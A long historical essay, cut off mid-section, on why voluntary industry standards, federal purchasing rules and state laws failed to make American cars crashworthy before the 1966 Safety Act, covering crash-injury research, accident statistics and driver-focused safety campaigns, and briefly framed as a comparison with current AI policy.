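# Why voluntary, purchasing and state measures failed to make American cars crashworthy before 1966, and what carries over to AI safety

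## The crash problem, three attempted remedies and five explanations for their failure

Motor vehicle accidents killed about 1.5 million people in the United States between 1900 and 1964. Over the same period, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), the federal government issued safety regulations for railroads, aircraft and ships but left cars to the states. Congress changed this in September 1966 with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required a federal official to set safety standards for new cars. Before then, Americans had tried three other ways to make cars safer: standards that the industry wrote and accepted voluntarily, rules for the cars that the federal government bought, and state law. Each put some equipment into cars, but none produced a car designed as a whole to protect people in a crash.

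In December 2026, American policy on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also relies mainly on voluntary commitments, purchasing rules and state laws. Whether these will fall short in the same way depends on why they fell short for cars, which people were already arguing about in the 1950s.

### The second collision

On February 18, 1964, Erling David Larsen was driving a borrowed 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when he had a head-on collision. The impact, on the left front corner, drove the steering mechanism backward into his head. Larsen sued General Motors (GM), claiming that the car's design had caused injuries he would otherwise have escaped, or had made his injuries worse, because a Corvair's steering shaft moved back much further in such an impact than other cars' did. He did not claim that the design had caused the accident, according to the court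 opinion on Justia. GM replied, in the passage reproduced in vLex's *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, that manufacturers had no legal duty to make a car safer to occupy in a collision.

The car struck something, and then a part of the car struck Larsen. Occupants are injured in what safety researchers call the second collision, their impact with the car's interior or with the ground after ejection. *Safety Sells*, a history of the airbag (Albaum, 2005), suggests that two public health physicians, William Haddon and James Goddard, may have coined the term. They argued in 1962 that a car may do little to cause most accidents but is involved in every one that injures someone, and that nobody gets hurt without a second collision.

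Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. Good brakes and headlights help a driver avoid a crash but don't make the car more crashworthy. Haddon and Goddard distinguished "active" measures from "passive" ones, which work without any action by the occupant. A steering column that collapsed on impact would have protected Larsen whatever he did, whereas a lap belt protects only someone who has fastened it. Haddon later compared passive protection to pasteurizing milk and chlorinating water, which spare people the trouble of boiling their own. He and Goddard also concluded that companies should not wait for the public to ask for such measures.

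### From the Hoover conference to the 1966 Act

About 38,000 people died on American roads in 1960, and about as many in 1961. The toll then climbed every year. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024) gives 43,564 deaths for 1963, 47,700 for 1964 and more than 49,000 for 1965, and Albaum's figure for 1966 is 53,000. Deaths per 100 million miles of travel rose as well, from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.6 in 1964, so heavier traffic accounts for only part of the increase. (The official series do not quite agree. An adjusted count in the Federal Highway Administration's *The Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2024) puts 1960 at 36,399.)

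National efforts to reduce the toll went back to 1924, when Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, convened a conference on street and highway safety. The motor vehicle was one of eight subjects it chose to study, along with others such as statistics, traffic control, education and insurance. The lasting results of these early conferences were rules for drivers and roads: a model traffic code and, in 1935, a manual of uniform signs and signals. The conference had also made recommendations about vehicles. The National Safety Council, a private body that promoted careful driving, counted 26 on design when it defended its record four decades later.

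Congress took up the car itself in 1956, when Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, held the first House hearings on traffic safety. Physicians testified about the injuries they treated, and carmakers said they were dedicated to safety. The first witness, Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, listed three options: voluntary action by the companies, with immunity from antitrust law so that competitors could agree on designs; industry standards issued by a public body such as Cornell University; or national standards with legal force. Roberts settled for a narrower bill on the safety equipment of cars bought by the government. The House passed it in three successive sessions. The Senate passed it only in 1964, after Warren Magnuson, chairman of its Commerce Committee, traded his support for Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for fishermen. President Johnson signed it on August 30, 1964,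 and Roberts lost his seat that November.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened his own hearings on March 22, 1965. Over the next year his subcommittee questioned 46 witnesses in 11 sessions. One of its unpaid advisers was Ralph Nader, a young lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. Nader attacked the Corvair in his first chapter and later almost everyone who worked on road safety, including the National Safety Council, the insurers and the engineers.

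GM's response to Nader changed the politics. Shortly before his book was published, the company hired an attorney, who hired a detective agency to investigate him. When the press found out in March 1966, GM said it had made a routine inquiry into whether Nader was working for people suing over the Corvair. The detectives had in fact asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he disliked Jews. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) quotes a recording that came out in Nader's later lawsuit, in which the attorney explains that GM wanted something on Nader "to shut him up." GM's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee on March 22, 1966, on national television. The company settled the lawsuit in 1970 for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

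Johnson had sent Congress a safety bill on March 2, 1966, just before the scandal broke. According to the University of Delaware Library's account of the bill, Ribicoff objected that it allowed the government to set standards but did not require it to. Congress made the standards mandatory. The Senate passed its version 76 to 0 in June, the House approved the final text 365 to 0, and Johnson signed the Act on September 9. The scandal probably helps explain why the law was so strong and came so quickly, but it can't explain why the previous forty years had produced so little.

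### How each route was supposed to change a car

The voluntary route relied on the companies to act. Engineers on the committees of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body, wrote most of the technical standards for cars, and the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), the carmakers' trade body, represented the companies in Washington. A company that ignored a standard faced no penalty. Any pressure came from physicians, publicity and the prospect of federal action. John Connor, the Secretary of Commerce and a former GM director, told Detroit businessmen in January 1966 that the more responsibly the industry led, the less pressure there would be for federal action. The companies had long faced that threat. In 1936 a conference appointed by President Roosevelt urged them to make car bodies safer without waiting for government requirements, and according to Albaum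 they ignored it.

Under the federal purchasing remedy, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for the government, would not buy a car that lacked the required devices. But the GSA told Congress in 1959 that it bought only about 10,000 vehicles a year in a market of millions, so losing those sales alone would hardly have worried manufacturers. The plan therefore depended on manufacturers making the equipment standard on every car. Roberts hoped they would, presumably because they would rather build one version than two.

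On paper, state legislatures had the most power over car design, since a state could forbid the sale or registration of a car that lacked a given part. Because cars were mass-produced, a manufacturer that did not want to build a special car for New York had to change all its cars or fight the law. Something like this happened with seat belts. After New York passed a belt law, the major manufacturers announced in 1961 that all their 1962 models would have anchorages for lap belts, though not the belts. For rules that went beyond a single part, Congress had given the states permission in 1958 to form compacts. By July 1960 no state had taken any step toward a compact, and the joint body that was to propose common equipment rules, the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission (VESC), did not start work until 1965.

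### What "failed" means

Manufacturers did make some safety changes before 1966. In 1954, Cornell researchers linked deaths to ejection through open doors, and manufacturers then began to install safer door latches. Front lap belts became standard equipment after January 1, 1964, and some companies sold padded dashboards as an option.

These were separate parts, so a Corvair driver in 1964 could have a belt anchorage and still sit behind a steering shaft that moved toward his head. Nader complained that the industry had steered the GSA toward a "gadget" approach and away from the structure of the car. One can accept that distinction without accepting his account of who was to blame. Engineers of the day were already able to design a whole car for crash protection. Between 1951 and 1961, the Liberty Mutual insurance company financed two prototypes, the Survival Cars, meant to let occupants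 survive a crash at 40 to 50 miles per hour. The carmakers ignored or derided them.

The three routes therefore "failed" in a narrow sense. They delivered some equipment, but none delivered tested protection across the whole car, with doors, seats, steering, interior surfaces and restraints that work together in a crash. Annual deaths are a poor measure of this failure because they also depend on how far and how fast people drive, the roads and medical care.

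### Five explanations and a rival

Politicians most readily blamed the failure on divided jurisdiction. Fifty state legislatures shared responsibility for cars that a handful of companies designed for the whole country. Johnson warned state governors in 1966 that fifty different standards would "breed chaos," and Nader called the VESC a needless layer between the states and Washington. Albaum, who builds on the historian Joel Eastman's *Styling vs. Safety* (1984), reports that a carmakers' association had lobbied strenuously for national regulation in the first decade of the twentieth century, but that Congress saw no need to supersede the states.

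Nader himself emphasized industry control of standards. In his account, the companies' engineers dominated the SAE's work, their money supported the safety organizations, and their comments weakened the GSA's list up to the day it went to the printer. The Justice Department held a milder version of this view. In 1966 it objected that the industry's counterproposal, which would have routed federal standards through the VESC, left the timing of new devices largely to the companies.

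Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had chaired a traffic safety committee in New York State, argued that crash data were weak in a 1959 magazine article, "Epidemic on the Highways." The National Safety Council counted 1.4 million road injuries in 1957, while the Public Health Service counted nearly 5 million. Official bodies whose counts differed more than threefold were unlikely to know which parts of a car had caused the injuries. Nader added that the Council's figures did not distinguish between makes and models.

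In the same article, Moynihan attacked the view that carelessness causes accidents and that the remedy is to improve drivers. He thought it hopeless to manage the temperament of eighty million drivers when perhaps a dozen people controlled the design of cars. John Gordon, GM's president in 1961, defended the older view, calling it defeatism to stop teaching drivers to avoid accidents and try to make collisions harmless instead.

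One explanation is the lack of enforcement. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded in its 1966 report that promoting safety through voluntary standards had largely failed. Roberts had reached the same view by 1959 and saw no point in further talk of industry self-regulation.

A rival explanation, which needs none of these five, is that buyers did not want safety and companies built what buyers wanted. At the 1959 hearings, Paul Ackerman of Chrysler reported his dealers' estimate that fewer than 1 percent of customers wanted seat belts. According to Albaum, the carmakers did not press this argument in 1966, although others often attributed it to them. The best statement of it came from a supporter of regulation, Representative Charles Bennett of Florida. He argued that a company that added cost or gave up horsepower for safety would lose customers to its rivals, so only a rule that bound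 all of them could work. On Bennett's reasoning, the market explanation is an argument for enforcement. The Senate committee declined to judge whether safety sold, and blamed the industry's belief that it did not. It also thought that buyers had no means of comparing the safety of different models. If so, their purchases are weak evidence of what they wanted.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each claim.

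| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided jurisdiction | States passed conflicting or empty rules, and a good law changed cars only in its own state | One large state's law changed cars across the country |
| Industry control of standards | Drafts grew weaker after company engineers commented on them | Independent experts with the same knowledge wrote nothing stricter |
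| Weak crash data | Engineers did not know which parts injured people until the mid-1960s | Companies had sound findings for years and left their designs alone |
| Driver-focused framing | Police forms, campaigns and courts left out the car, and officials who looked at the car acted differently | Officials accepted the car's role and still required nothing |
| Lack of enforcement | Protective parts spread faster once the law compelled them | Parts spread as fast without compulsion |
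| Buyers did not want safety | Informed buyers turned down equipment they could afford | Buyers took it when companies offered and advertised it |

### What one case can support

Albaum warns in his foreword that "a single case can never establish any generalization." In this case, all five conditions were present for decades, and all five changed within a few months of 1966, so their effects are hard to separate. Congress moved authority over new cars to Washington, took the writing of standards away from the industry, authorized federal research and attached penalties. Johnson put Haddon in charge, who had spent years arguing against the driver-focused view. If cars improved afterward, the cause could be any one of these changes or only their combination. Prosperity and a growing consumer movement were also at work in the same years, and there is no comparison case in which Congress changed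 only one condition.

Another problem is that the sources are not all impartial or independent. Nader wrote to build a case, and the National Safety Council disputed much of what he wrote about it. The Federal Highway Administration's history of the period retells his book at length. Albaum says he is not neutral. He served for eighteen years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which supported his study and had long promoted airbags.

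Although the case has a single national outcome, states passed different laws, companies made different choices, and door latches, belts and steering columns changed at different times. Comparing these differences can rule out an explanation. For example, if every company had good crash data by 1955 and did nothing with it, then missing data did not hold them back in 1960. Such comparisons are much weaker evidence that the remaining explanation was the cause, and weaker still as a guide to other industries.

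## Crash experiments and accident statistics

By the mid-1950s American researchers knew fairly well how cars injured the people inside them, but the public still had no way to tell whether one make injured people more often than another. "Weak data" can therefore refer to two claims, for which the evidence is very different: that engineers did not know how to build a safer car, or that outsiders could not show which company had failed to build one.

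### What a body can survive

Doctors noticed the problem first. In the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired faces that had hit dashboards, designed a padded dashboard and put seat belts in his own car. Walter Chrysler listened to him, and Albaum reports that the 1937 Dodge had safer handles and knobs. But to decide how much padding was enough, engineers needed some idea of how much force a body can take, which they could not get from a surgeon's experience.

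Hugh DeHaven, an inventor who had left engineering school a year early, was the only survivor of a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot in 1917. People usually attributed such survivals to luck. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, relates that DeHaven returned to the question of why people survive such accidents in 1935, after he saw a car accident that badly injured the driver's face. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, studied hospital patients with head injuries from falls, and collected newspaper reports of people who had survived falls from great heights. In 1942 he published a paper on eight of these falls, from 50 to 150 feet, in the journal *War Medicine*. He could work out the speed at impact from the height of the fall, and the distance over which the body had stopped from the dent in the ground or roof. From these he could calculate the force.

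One of DeHaven's cases was a man who fell from a smokestack onto loose rubble, spent a day in the hospital and went back to work. DeHaven put the force on him at just under 25,000 pounds. In *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, Nader quotes the paper's conclusion that the body can tolerate 200 times the force of gravity (200 g) for brief intervals if the force acts across its long axis.

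The eight survivors were an unusual sample. Newspapers had picked them because their survival was astonishing, and nobody knew how many people had died under the same forces. In 1941 New York's chief medical examiner objected that no two humans were alike, so one person's injuries could not support a general rule. That objection holds against 200 g as an estimate of what most people can stand, but DeHaven's advice to designers relied only on the claim that a longer stop is gentler for everybody.

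The physics is simple. A body that slows evenly from speed *v* to rest has an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers the stopping distance *d* in a time of 2*d*/*v*. Dividing the speed lost by that time gives the deceleration:

a = v² / 2d

A person travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 meters per second, who is stopped by a hard surface that gives by 2.5 centimeters decelerates at about 3,600 meters per second squared, or 370 g. If they stop over 60 centimeters, the deceleration is about 15 g. Speed matters more than distance because deceleration rises with the square of speed, so at 60 mph the same 60 centimeters gives 61 g. DeHaven liked to say that hitting a surface at 50 mph was easier on the head than slipping on ice, provided the surface dented by five or six inches. This is consistent with the formula, which gives between 165 and 200 g for the dented surface and more than 200 g for a head that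 hits ice at 15 mph, unless the head has more than about a centimeter in which to stop.

In a frontal crash, the car's front end provides most of the stopping distance by crumpling. A belted occupant slows down with the car over that distance, while an unbelted one keeps moving until he hits the dashboard (the "second collision") and has to stop in the distance it yields.

The formula gives only an average, and the peak in a real crash may be twice as high. It gives the same result for a narrow knob and a broad pad, although the knob concentrates the force on a few square centimeters of skull. It doesn't include the direction of the force, the part of the body or the person's age. It also doesn't account for a steering shaft that moves toward the driver, as Larsen's did, and reduces his stopping distance.

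Colonel John Stapp, an Air Force physician, tested the principle on living people. In April 1963 he told Kenneth Roberts's subcommittee that a volunteer strapped to a rocket sled had slowed from 154 mph to 34 mph in a quarter of a second without injury, an average of about 22 g (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *National Accident Prevention Center*, 1963). By Stapp's reckoning, the rider had undergone fifty times the change in kinetic energy of a man who falls ten feet onto a concrete floor, which might fracture his skull. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the Department of Transportation, reports that the sled project found that a body in a proper belt and harness could withstand 4,870 pounds without injury. For a 170-pound man, that is nearly 29 times his weight, well above the 15 g of the example.

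From 1955 to 1958 Stapp also crashed cars. The Air Force had a reason to pay for this, since car crashes hospitalized more of its people than anything else. The program cost about $30,000 a year and used wrecks from salvage yards, whose engines were in such bad condition that the cars had to be towed into the crash. It lost its funding in 1958. Stapp said the Air Force had made the results available to the car industry.

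### Indiana and Cornell

Sled tests could show what a restrained body can withstand, but not what was happening to people on the road. Elmer Paul, a sergeant in the Indiana State Police, began to find out in 1949, when he had officers record the injuries of people who died in crashes they might have survived. The two patterns that stood out were victims striking the inside of the car and victims being thrown out of it. But Paul's records couldn't establish that ejection is dangerous, because they covered only deaths and left out the people who were thrown out and lived.

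DeHaven, by then director of crash injury research at Cornell, based a larger study on Paul's. In 1951, Liberty Mutual and Hickok, a leading maker of seat belts, had asked Cornell to find out how cars injure people. The resulting project, Automotive Crash Injury Research (ACIR), counted the Army among its sponsors and started collecting data in 1953 in selected counties of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina. For sixty days, highway patrolmen and doctors filled out long forms on every wreck in the sample areas, recording damage to the car and injuries, including minor ones. Ronan calls this the first statistically valid collection of accident injury data.

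The report came out in December 1954. About 20 percent of the victims had been injured because they were thrown from the car, and ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Many people believed that being "thrown clear" would save them. ACIR recommended seat belts and door latches that would hold in a crash.

Part of the doubling may come from the severity of the crash, since a crash violent enough to burst a door is probably also more dangerous for those who stay inside. Others predicted that belts would cut deaths by 35 to 50 percent, but the Cornell project declined to give any figure, and John Moore, who succeeded DeHaven, said he could not agree with those who did. Hickok had a commercial interest in the answer, though the Army had none.

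Medical societies thought the evidence was good enough to act on. Colorado's state medical society asked carmakers in October 1953 to fit all cars with belts that met the federal specification for aircraft, a load of 3,000 pounds. In June 1954 the American Medical Association asked them to consider belts and to put more emphasis on safety in design. The American College of Surgeons wanted more in February 1955, two months after the Cornell report: doors that would not open on impact, seats that would not come loose, interiors that absorbed energy, and belts or other restraints able to resist at least 20 g.

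All these resolutions asked the companies to act voluntarily. By November 1955 some doctors had given up on voluntary action. At the American Medical Association's meeting in Boston, Clarence Owen of the Michigan delegation proposed asking the President for a national body to regulate car safety.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

Haddon turned these findings into a general theory. He held that an injury happens when the body receives more energy than it can withstand, or when something interferes with its normal exchange of energy, as in suffocation or frostbite. The energy might be mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or radiation. Moynihan, by then an assistant secretary of labor, explained the theory to Roberts's subcommittee in 1963. In a car crash the energy is mechanical, and the car's design determines how much of it reaches the occupant and how fast.

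At a symposium in April 1966, published as the National Academy of Engineering's *Traffic Safety* (1967), Haddon divided accidents into the period before the crash, the crash itself, and the rescue and treatment afterward. Drinking or a burst tire may start a crash, but a door that stays shut affects the injuries whatever the cause, and someone who survives the impact can still die because the ambulance is slow. He thought the usual argument against changing cars confused these phases. Drivers play the largest part in causing crashes, but that doesn't mean the car is unimportant once a crash has begun.

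Official records mostly covered the pre-crash phase. Police forms concentrated on what the driver had done wrong, and even defects that helped to cause a crash seldom appeared on them. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, written after he took over the federal program, Haddon noted that death rates tended to fall where states introduced vehicle inspection, and inferred that faulty cars caused more crashes than police reports showed. The inference is reasonable but loose, since a state that starts inspecting cars may be taking other safety measures at the same time.

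### What nobody counted

Moynihan told the subcommittee that half a century of accident statistics, except Cornell's, had been "almost wholly useless." Some of the figures had been worse than useless, in his view, because they misled people. Agencies had noticed that certain drivers had several accidents and concluded that these drivers were somehow different from others. Chance alone would produce such drivers. Suppose 1,000 equally careful people each average one accident every five years. In any year, about 18 will have two or more. Moynihan also said that the country had only about fifty competent people doing basic research on accidents.

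Official injury counts still differed threefold in the 1960s. President Kennedy gave Congress the low figure in 1961, while the National Health Survey, which interviewed households, still found 4.7 million injuries. Part of the gap came from a difference in definition that newspaper readers would hardly have noticed. *Toward Safer Cars*, a 1966 article in Time, gives 1.8 million for 1965 and specifies that these were disabling injuries.

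Data on exposure, meaning how much each kind of car was driven and in what conditions, were also missing. Without them, a count of deaths in Chevrolets mainly reflects how many Chevrolets were sold. National mileage was itself an estimate, and a national total does not give the mileage of a particular model. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first national estimate to 1923, so the rates for earlier years in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2024* (2026) must rest on later reconstructions.

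No federal office had the job of filling these gaps. The bill before Roberts's subcommittee in 1963, which he had also introduced in the previous Congress, would have created a national center for accident research and information. The Bureau of Public Roads complained that the bill's wording was broad enough to let the center duplicate the Bureau's work. The National Safety Council wanted the proposal cut down to a research laboratory. The federal government did not begin an annual census of motor vehicle deaths until 1975, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026).

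### Who paid for the data

ACIR came closest to a national source of accident data. By 1958, sixteen states were sending it reports and carmakers were paying for part of its work. *Preliminary Report Automobile Side Window Glass*, a Cornell paper from that year, acknowledges money from the Army and the National Institutes of Health, and additional grants from Ford and Chrysler to expand the work. Public money remained important, and the Public Health Service awarded the project nearly $1.6 million for 1963 to 1967. *Automotive crash injury research*, a volume of injury tabulations, was prepared jointly for the Public Health Service and the AMA.

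If carmakers' money influenced Cornell's research, it more likely affected the questions Cornell asked than the results it reported. Cornell published the ejection finding, which reflected badly on every company's doors, before the 1958 paper recorded any carmaker's support. But its reports on ejection and window glass dealt with parts. Engineers could use them to improve a latch or a window, and Ford drew on Cornell's work for its 1956 models, but the reports didn't help a buyer choose between a Ford and a Plymouth. A project that wanted the cooperation of several carmakers had good reason to avoid ranking them, whether or not anyone asked it to.

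Insurers were better placed to make the comparison. A large insurer knows how many cars of each model it covers and what it pays out on them, so its files contain both the injuries and a measure of exposure. The public did not see these files. Nader charged that insurers had known about unsafe designs for years and even, according to the Federal Highway Administration's summary, that carmakers had confidentially compensated them for claims. It is unclear how often that happened, but if the charge is right, the secrecy suited both parties, because the insurer got its money back and the carmaker kept the defect out of the news. Even if published, claims files would not have been conclusive, because a model favored by young men who drive fast could have high claims however well it protected them.

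### Two death rates

The figures that did reach the public supported opposite stories, depending on what one divided the deaths by.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| 1961 | 5.2 | about 21 |
| 1962 | 5.3 | about 22 |
| 1964 | 5.6 | 24.9 |

Between 1940 and 1964 the death rate per mile fell by half, but the death rate per person fell by only 5 percent because the average American was travelling almost twice as far. The choice of end year also affects the result. By 1961 the rate per person had fallen by about a fifth, but most of that improvement was gone three years later. Time's 1966 essay *Why Cars Must and Can Be Made Safer* reported both that deaths had jumped 29 percent since 1961 and that the rate per mile had fallen by two-thirds since the 1930s.

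The National Safety Council preferred the mileage rate because it allowed for the growth of travel. Its president, Howard Pyle, explained that in past years a fall in the rate per mile had usually outweighed a small rise in deaths. When the rate rose in 1962, Pyle called it a critical turning point, and the Council's statistician concluded that travel was outpacing the roads and the safety programs. The National Motorists Association's *Crash Data* also argues for the mileage rate, calling rates based on population "virtually meaningless" because people in different states drive in such different conditions and amounts.

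Deaths per mile is the better measure of how dangerous a given trip is, but deaths per person, or total deaths, are better measures of the harm cars do to the country. *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (Streetsblog USA, 2015) describes research by the sociologist Itai Vardi, who argues that the per-mile figure helped people get used to the deaths. Earlier accounts had described a particular dead child or given the year's total.

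Neither rate is much use for judging the design of cars. Kennedy told Congress in 1961 that deaths per mile on the new expressways were a fraction of those on ordinary roads. Moving traffic onto expressways would therefore lower the national rate even if the cars stayed the same. Measuring crashworthiness requires comparing how badly the occupants of different cars are hurt in impacts of similar violence. The Cornell forms, unlike the Council's headline rate, were a step toward that.

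### Were the data good enough?

Most of the knowledge needed to design safer cars existed before 1966. Haddon told the engineers that year that people had known since early in the Second World War the basic fact that a properly packaged body can usually survive the forces of a highway crash. The surgeons' list of 1955 covered the doors, seats, interior and restraints, which are most of what makes a car crashworthy.

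Moynihan, however, said in 1963 that very little was known about how design related to accidents and injuries. At the same 1966 symposium, B. J. Campbell, who headed accident research at Cornell's Aeronautical Laboratory, said that the country lacked the statistics to judge the vehicle's role in causing crashes or protecting people. Moynihan stressed ignorance because he was asking Congress to pay for research, while Haddon stressed knowledge because he wanted cars changed at once. But they were also talking about different things. Campbell needed to know how many lives a change would save and at what cost, which an engineer did not need to know to make a door stay shut.

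The best test of the weak-data explanation is what happened to Cornell's two recommendations, better door latches and front seat belts. Both came from the same report and rested on the same finding about ejection. Carmakers began to fit better latches within a couple of years, and Haddon, a critic of the industry, gave it credit for them. Front belts did not become standard for almost a decade. The change in latches suggests that good data influenced the companies, which supports the weak-data explanation. But data were not enough to make belts standard sooner, and ignorance of ejection can't explain the delay.

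Steering columns are a harder case because the surgeons did not name them. Haddon estimated in 1966 that steering assemblies had killed at least a quarter of a million of the half million drivers who had died so far. He called the estimate conservative but gave no source. Better counts might have put the column on the list sooner. But the danger could be recognized without a national survey, because a rigid shaft pointed at the driver's chest can be driven into it when the front of the car is pushed back.

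The data were too poor to hold a particular company to account. A critic would have needed public figures on injuries by model, with some measure of exposure, for crashes of similar severity. Without them, a carmaker could always reply that its customers drove faster. Campbell observed that those who wanted to do nothing could truthfully say they knew of no statistics showing a problem, while those who wanted sweeping change had few facts to support them.

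These data were missing partly because cars had been left to the industry and the states, and no public agency had the duty to run crash tests and publish the results. Staged crashes would have allowed fair comparisons between models without any accident statistics. Stapp had run a crash program on $30,000 a year, using other people's scrap. Crashing new cars would have cost more, though not much by the standards of a federal budget. Congress was also able to act without the data. It ordered safety standards in 1966, nine years before the federal government began its census of traffic deaths.

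## Safety campaigns, accident reports and court rulings that blamed drivers

In 1959 the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, told Congress that most accounts attributed nine in ten road accidents to the driver and the rest to the car or the road. The Bureau thought this figure might encourage people to be careful, but considered it "of doubtful validity" for broad studies of accidents. Campaigns, police records and courts continued to focus on the driver. According to the driver-focused explanation, this kept car design off the public agenda. The strength of that explanation depends on where the focus on drivers came from and whether officials who abandoned it acted differently.

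### The three E's

Safety campaigners summed up their program as the "three E's" of enforcement, education and engineering, which could have included car design. Nader traced the slogan to the Hoover conferences of the 1920s, in an argument that the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) quotes at length. He said the public soon came to understand that the first two words meant the motorist and that "engineering" meant the highway.

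The main national plan supports his claim, at least until 1960. In May 1946 President Truman recommended "modern techniques of enforcement, engineering, and education" to a conference of 2,000 officials and civic leaders. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, the conference produced an Action Program that covered accident records, uniform traffic laws, schools, policing, licensing and publicity. Its engineering part dealt with removing hazards from highways. The National Safety Council later said that a 1960 revision had added a section on vehicle engineering, so the plan had presumably lacked one for fourteen years.

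Truman had his own reasons for worrying about drivers. As a senator, he had found that only seven or eight jurisdictions required license applicants to know anything about driving. In his home state of Missouri, anyone could buy a license at the drugstore for 25 cents. His bill to set licensing requirements failed in the House because members thought the roads were the states' business. With licensing this lax, unqualified drivers were a real problem, not one that carmakers had invented.

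GM willingly discussed road safety. Kenneth Stonex, one of its leading safety engineers, removed every fixed object within 100 feet of the pavement at the company's proving ground, and he wanted the country to run at least 90 percent of its surface streets the same way. He was right that better roads save lives. The Bureau found that accident and death rates on highways with full control of access were a third to a half of those on highways without it. But Nader pointed out that three or four engineers could do GM's share of this work, and that the public would pay for the roads.

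The safety campaigns were enormous. President Eisenhower named December 15, 1954, Safe Driving Day and hoped for a day without a single accident. Fifty-one people died, compared with 60 on the matching Wednesday of the previous year. The National Safety Council's magazine called this a saving of 17.5 percent and calculated that the same saving every day would have spared more than 6,000 lives that year. But nine fewer deaths is a drop of 15 percent, and a daily count of about 55 varies by about seven in either direction by chance alone. The number of injured fell by nearly half, which is too much for chance, so people may well have driven more carefully that day. Repeating the effect every day would have been much harder, because a single day had required ten days of publicity in every medium.

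Before each holiday, the Council also predicted how many people would die on the roads. Nader complained that it could treat a toll above the forecast as proof that people needed its warnings, and a toll below it as proof that the warnings had worked. Worse, as Moynihan had noticed, the Council's forecast of 390 deaths for one New Year's weekend was about 10 percent lower than the toll for an ordinary period of that length.

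### How accident reports fed the campaigns

John Connor, the Secretary of Commerce, explained why the belief in driver error persisted. Police reports described accidents mainly in terms of traffic violations, liability law focused on who was at fault, and safe-driving campaigns reinforced the impression that drivers were to blame. His account suggests a cycle. Police officers attend crashes partly to enforce the traffic code, so they record which rule somebody broke. Statisticians add up the reports and find that drivers caused most accidents. Campaigners cite the total to ask for more enforcement, which produces more reports of the same kind. These reports seldom mentioned faulty vehicles, partly because, as the Bureau's 1959 report noted, the crash had destroyed the evidence or put it out of reach.

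Connor argued that because most motorists think they drive well, those who believe bad driving causes accidents conclude that a small group of accident-prone people must be responsible and that the state should take that group off the road. The Bureau had recently tested this idea and found that almost entirely different drivers had accidents each year, and that removing everyone with two or more accidents in one year would have "virtually no effect" on the next year's total.

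The arithmetic makes this less surprising. In the earlier example, 1,000 equally careful drivers have about 200 accidents a year, and about 18 drivers have two or more. Banning those 18 would prevent only the accidents they would have had the following year, fewer than four out of 200. Even if they were three times as dangerous as the average driver, the ban would prevent only about 5 percent of accidents.

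Driver behavior still mattered. The 1959 report put drinking as a factor in up to half of fatal accidents, but it could not find good evidence for the usual remedies. The standard road test had shown little relation to safety, and most studies of driver training were too badly designed to settle whether it worked. Publicity was a doubtful tool because most drivers believed they were better than average and so presumably thought the message was meant for other people.

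By 1963 people were raising some of these doubts at the campaigners' own meetings. Rex Whitton, the Federal Highway Administrator, told the National Safety Congress that accident records listed driver failure as the principal cause, yet engineers could build freeways with good safety records. He took this as a sign that drivers were often not really at fault, and he wanted to improve the vehicle as well as the road.

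### A presidential committee with private salaries

Eisenhower gave the campaigns the prestige of the White House. In July 1953 he told 28 business leaders that he was tired of losing three to four times as many people a year on the highways as in Korea. He then appointed an advisory committee chaired by Harlow Curtice, the president of GM. In April 1954 he replaced it with a continuing body, the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, again under Curtice. Its members represented labor, farmers, women, the press and other groups, and its task was to get communities to organize and apply the Action Program. By the committee's own count, only 114 of the 1,399 communities with more than 10,000 people had an effective safety organization by June 1955.

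Another GM executive, Light Yost, became secretary, and Curtice found private money for the salary and expenses of the staff director, William Bethea. Bethea's successor, William Foulis, and an assistant worked in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants, but a private body paid them. Nader put the cost at about $50,000 a year. He said most of the salary money came from the Automotive Safety Foundation, which four car executives had founded in 1937, and from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

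Bethea told Nader that the members "never want to talk about the vehicle" and that they were completely hostile to the federal government. He had left in frustration and may have exaggerated, but he had worked with them for seven years. The two attitudes were consistent, because anyone who saw safety as a matter of licensing, policing and schooling would naturally leave it to the states. Russell Brown, the Insurance Institute's president, told almost every audience that state governments had sovereignty over traffic.

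Officials in the Commerce Department tried to curb or dissolve the committee. They argued, among other things, that it gave the public the false impression that the federal government played an important role in highway safety. Secretary Luther Hodges sent the White House a draft order in January 1964, but William Randolph Hearst Jr., the newspaper publisher who had succeeded Curtice as chairman, had already persuaded President Johnson to keep the committee.

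### The National Safety Council's defense

Industrialists founded the National Safety Council in 1913 to prevent accidents of every kind, and by the 1950s it was the best-known advocate for road safety. Nader charged that it ignored the car and concentrated on drivers because it received money from the car industry. Howard Pyle, its president, sent Ribicoff's subcommittee a rebuttal in March 1966.

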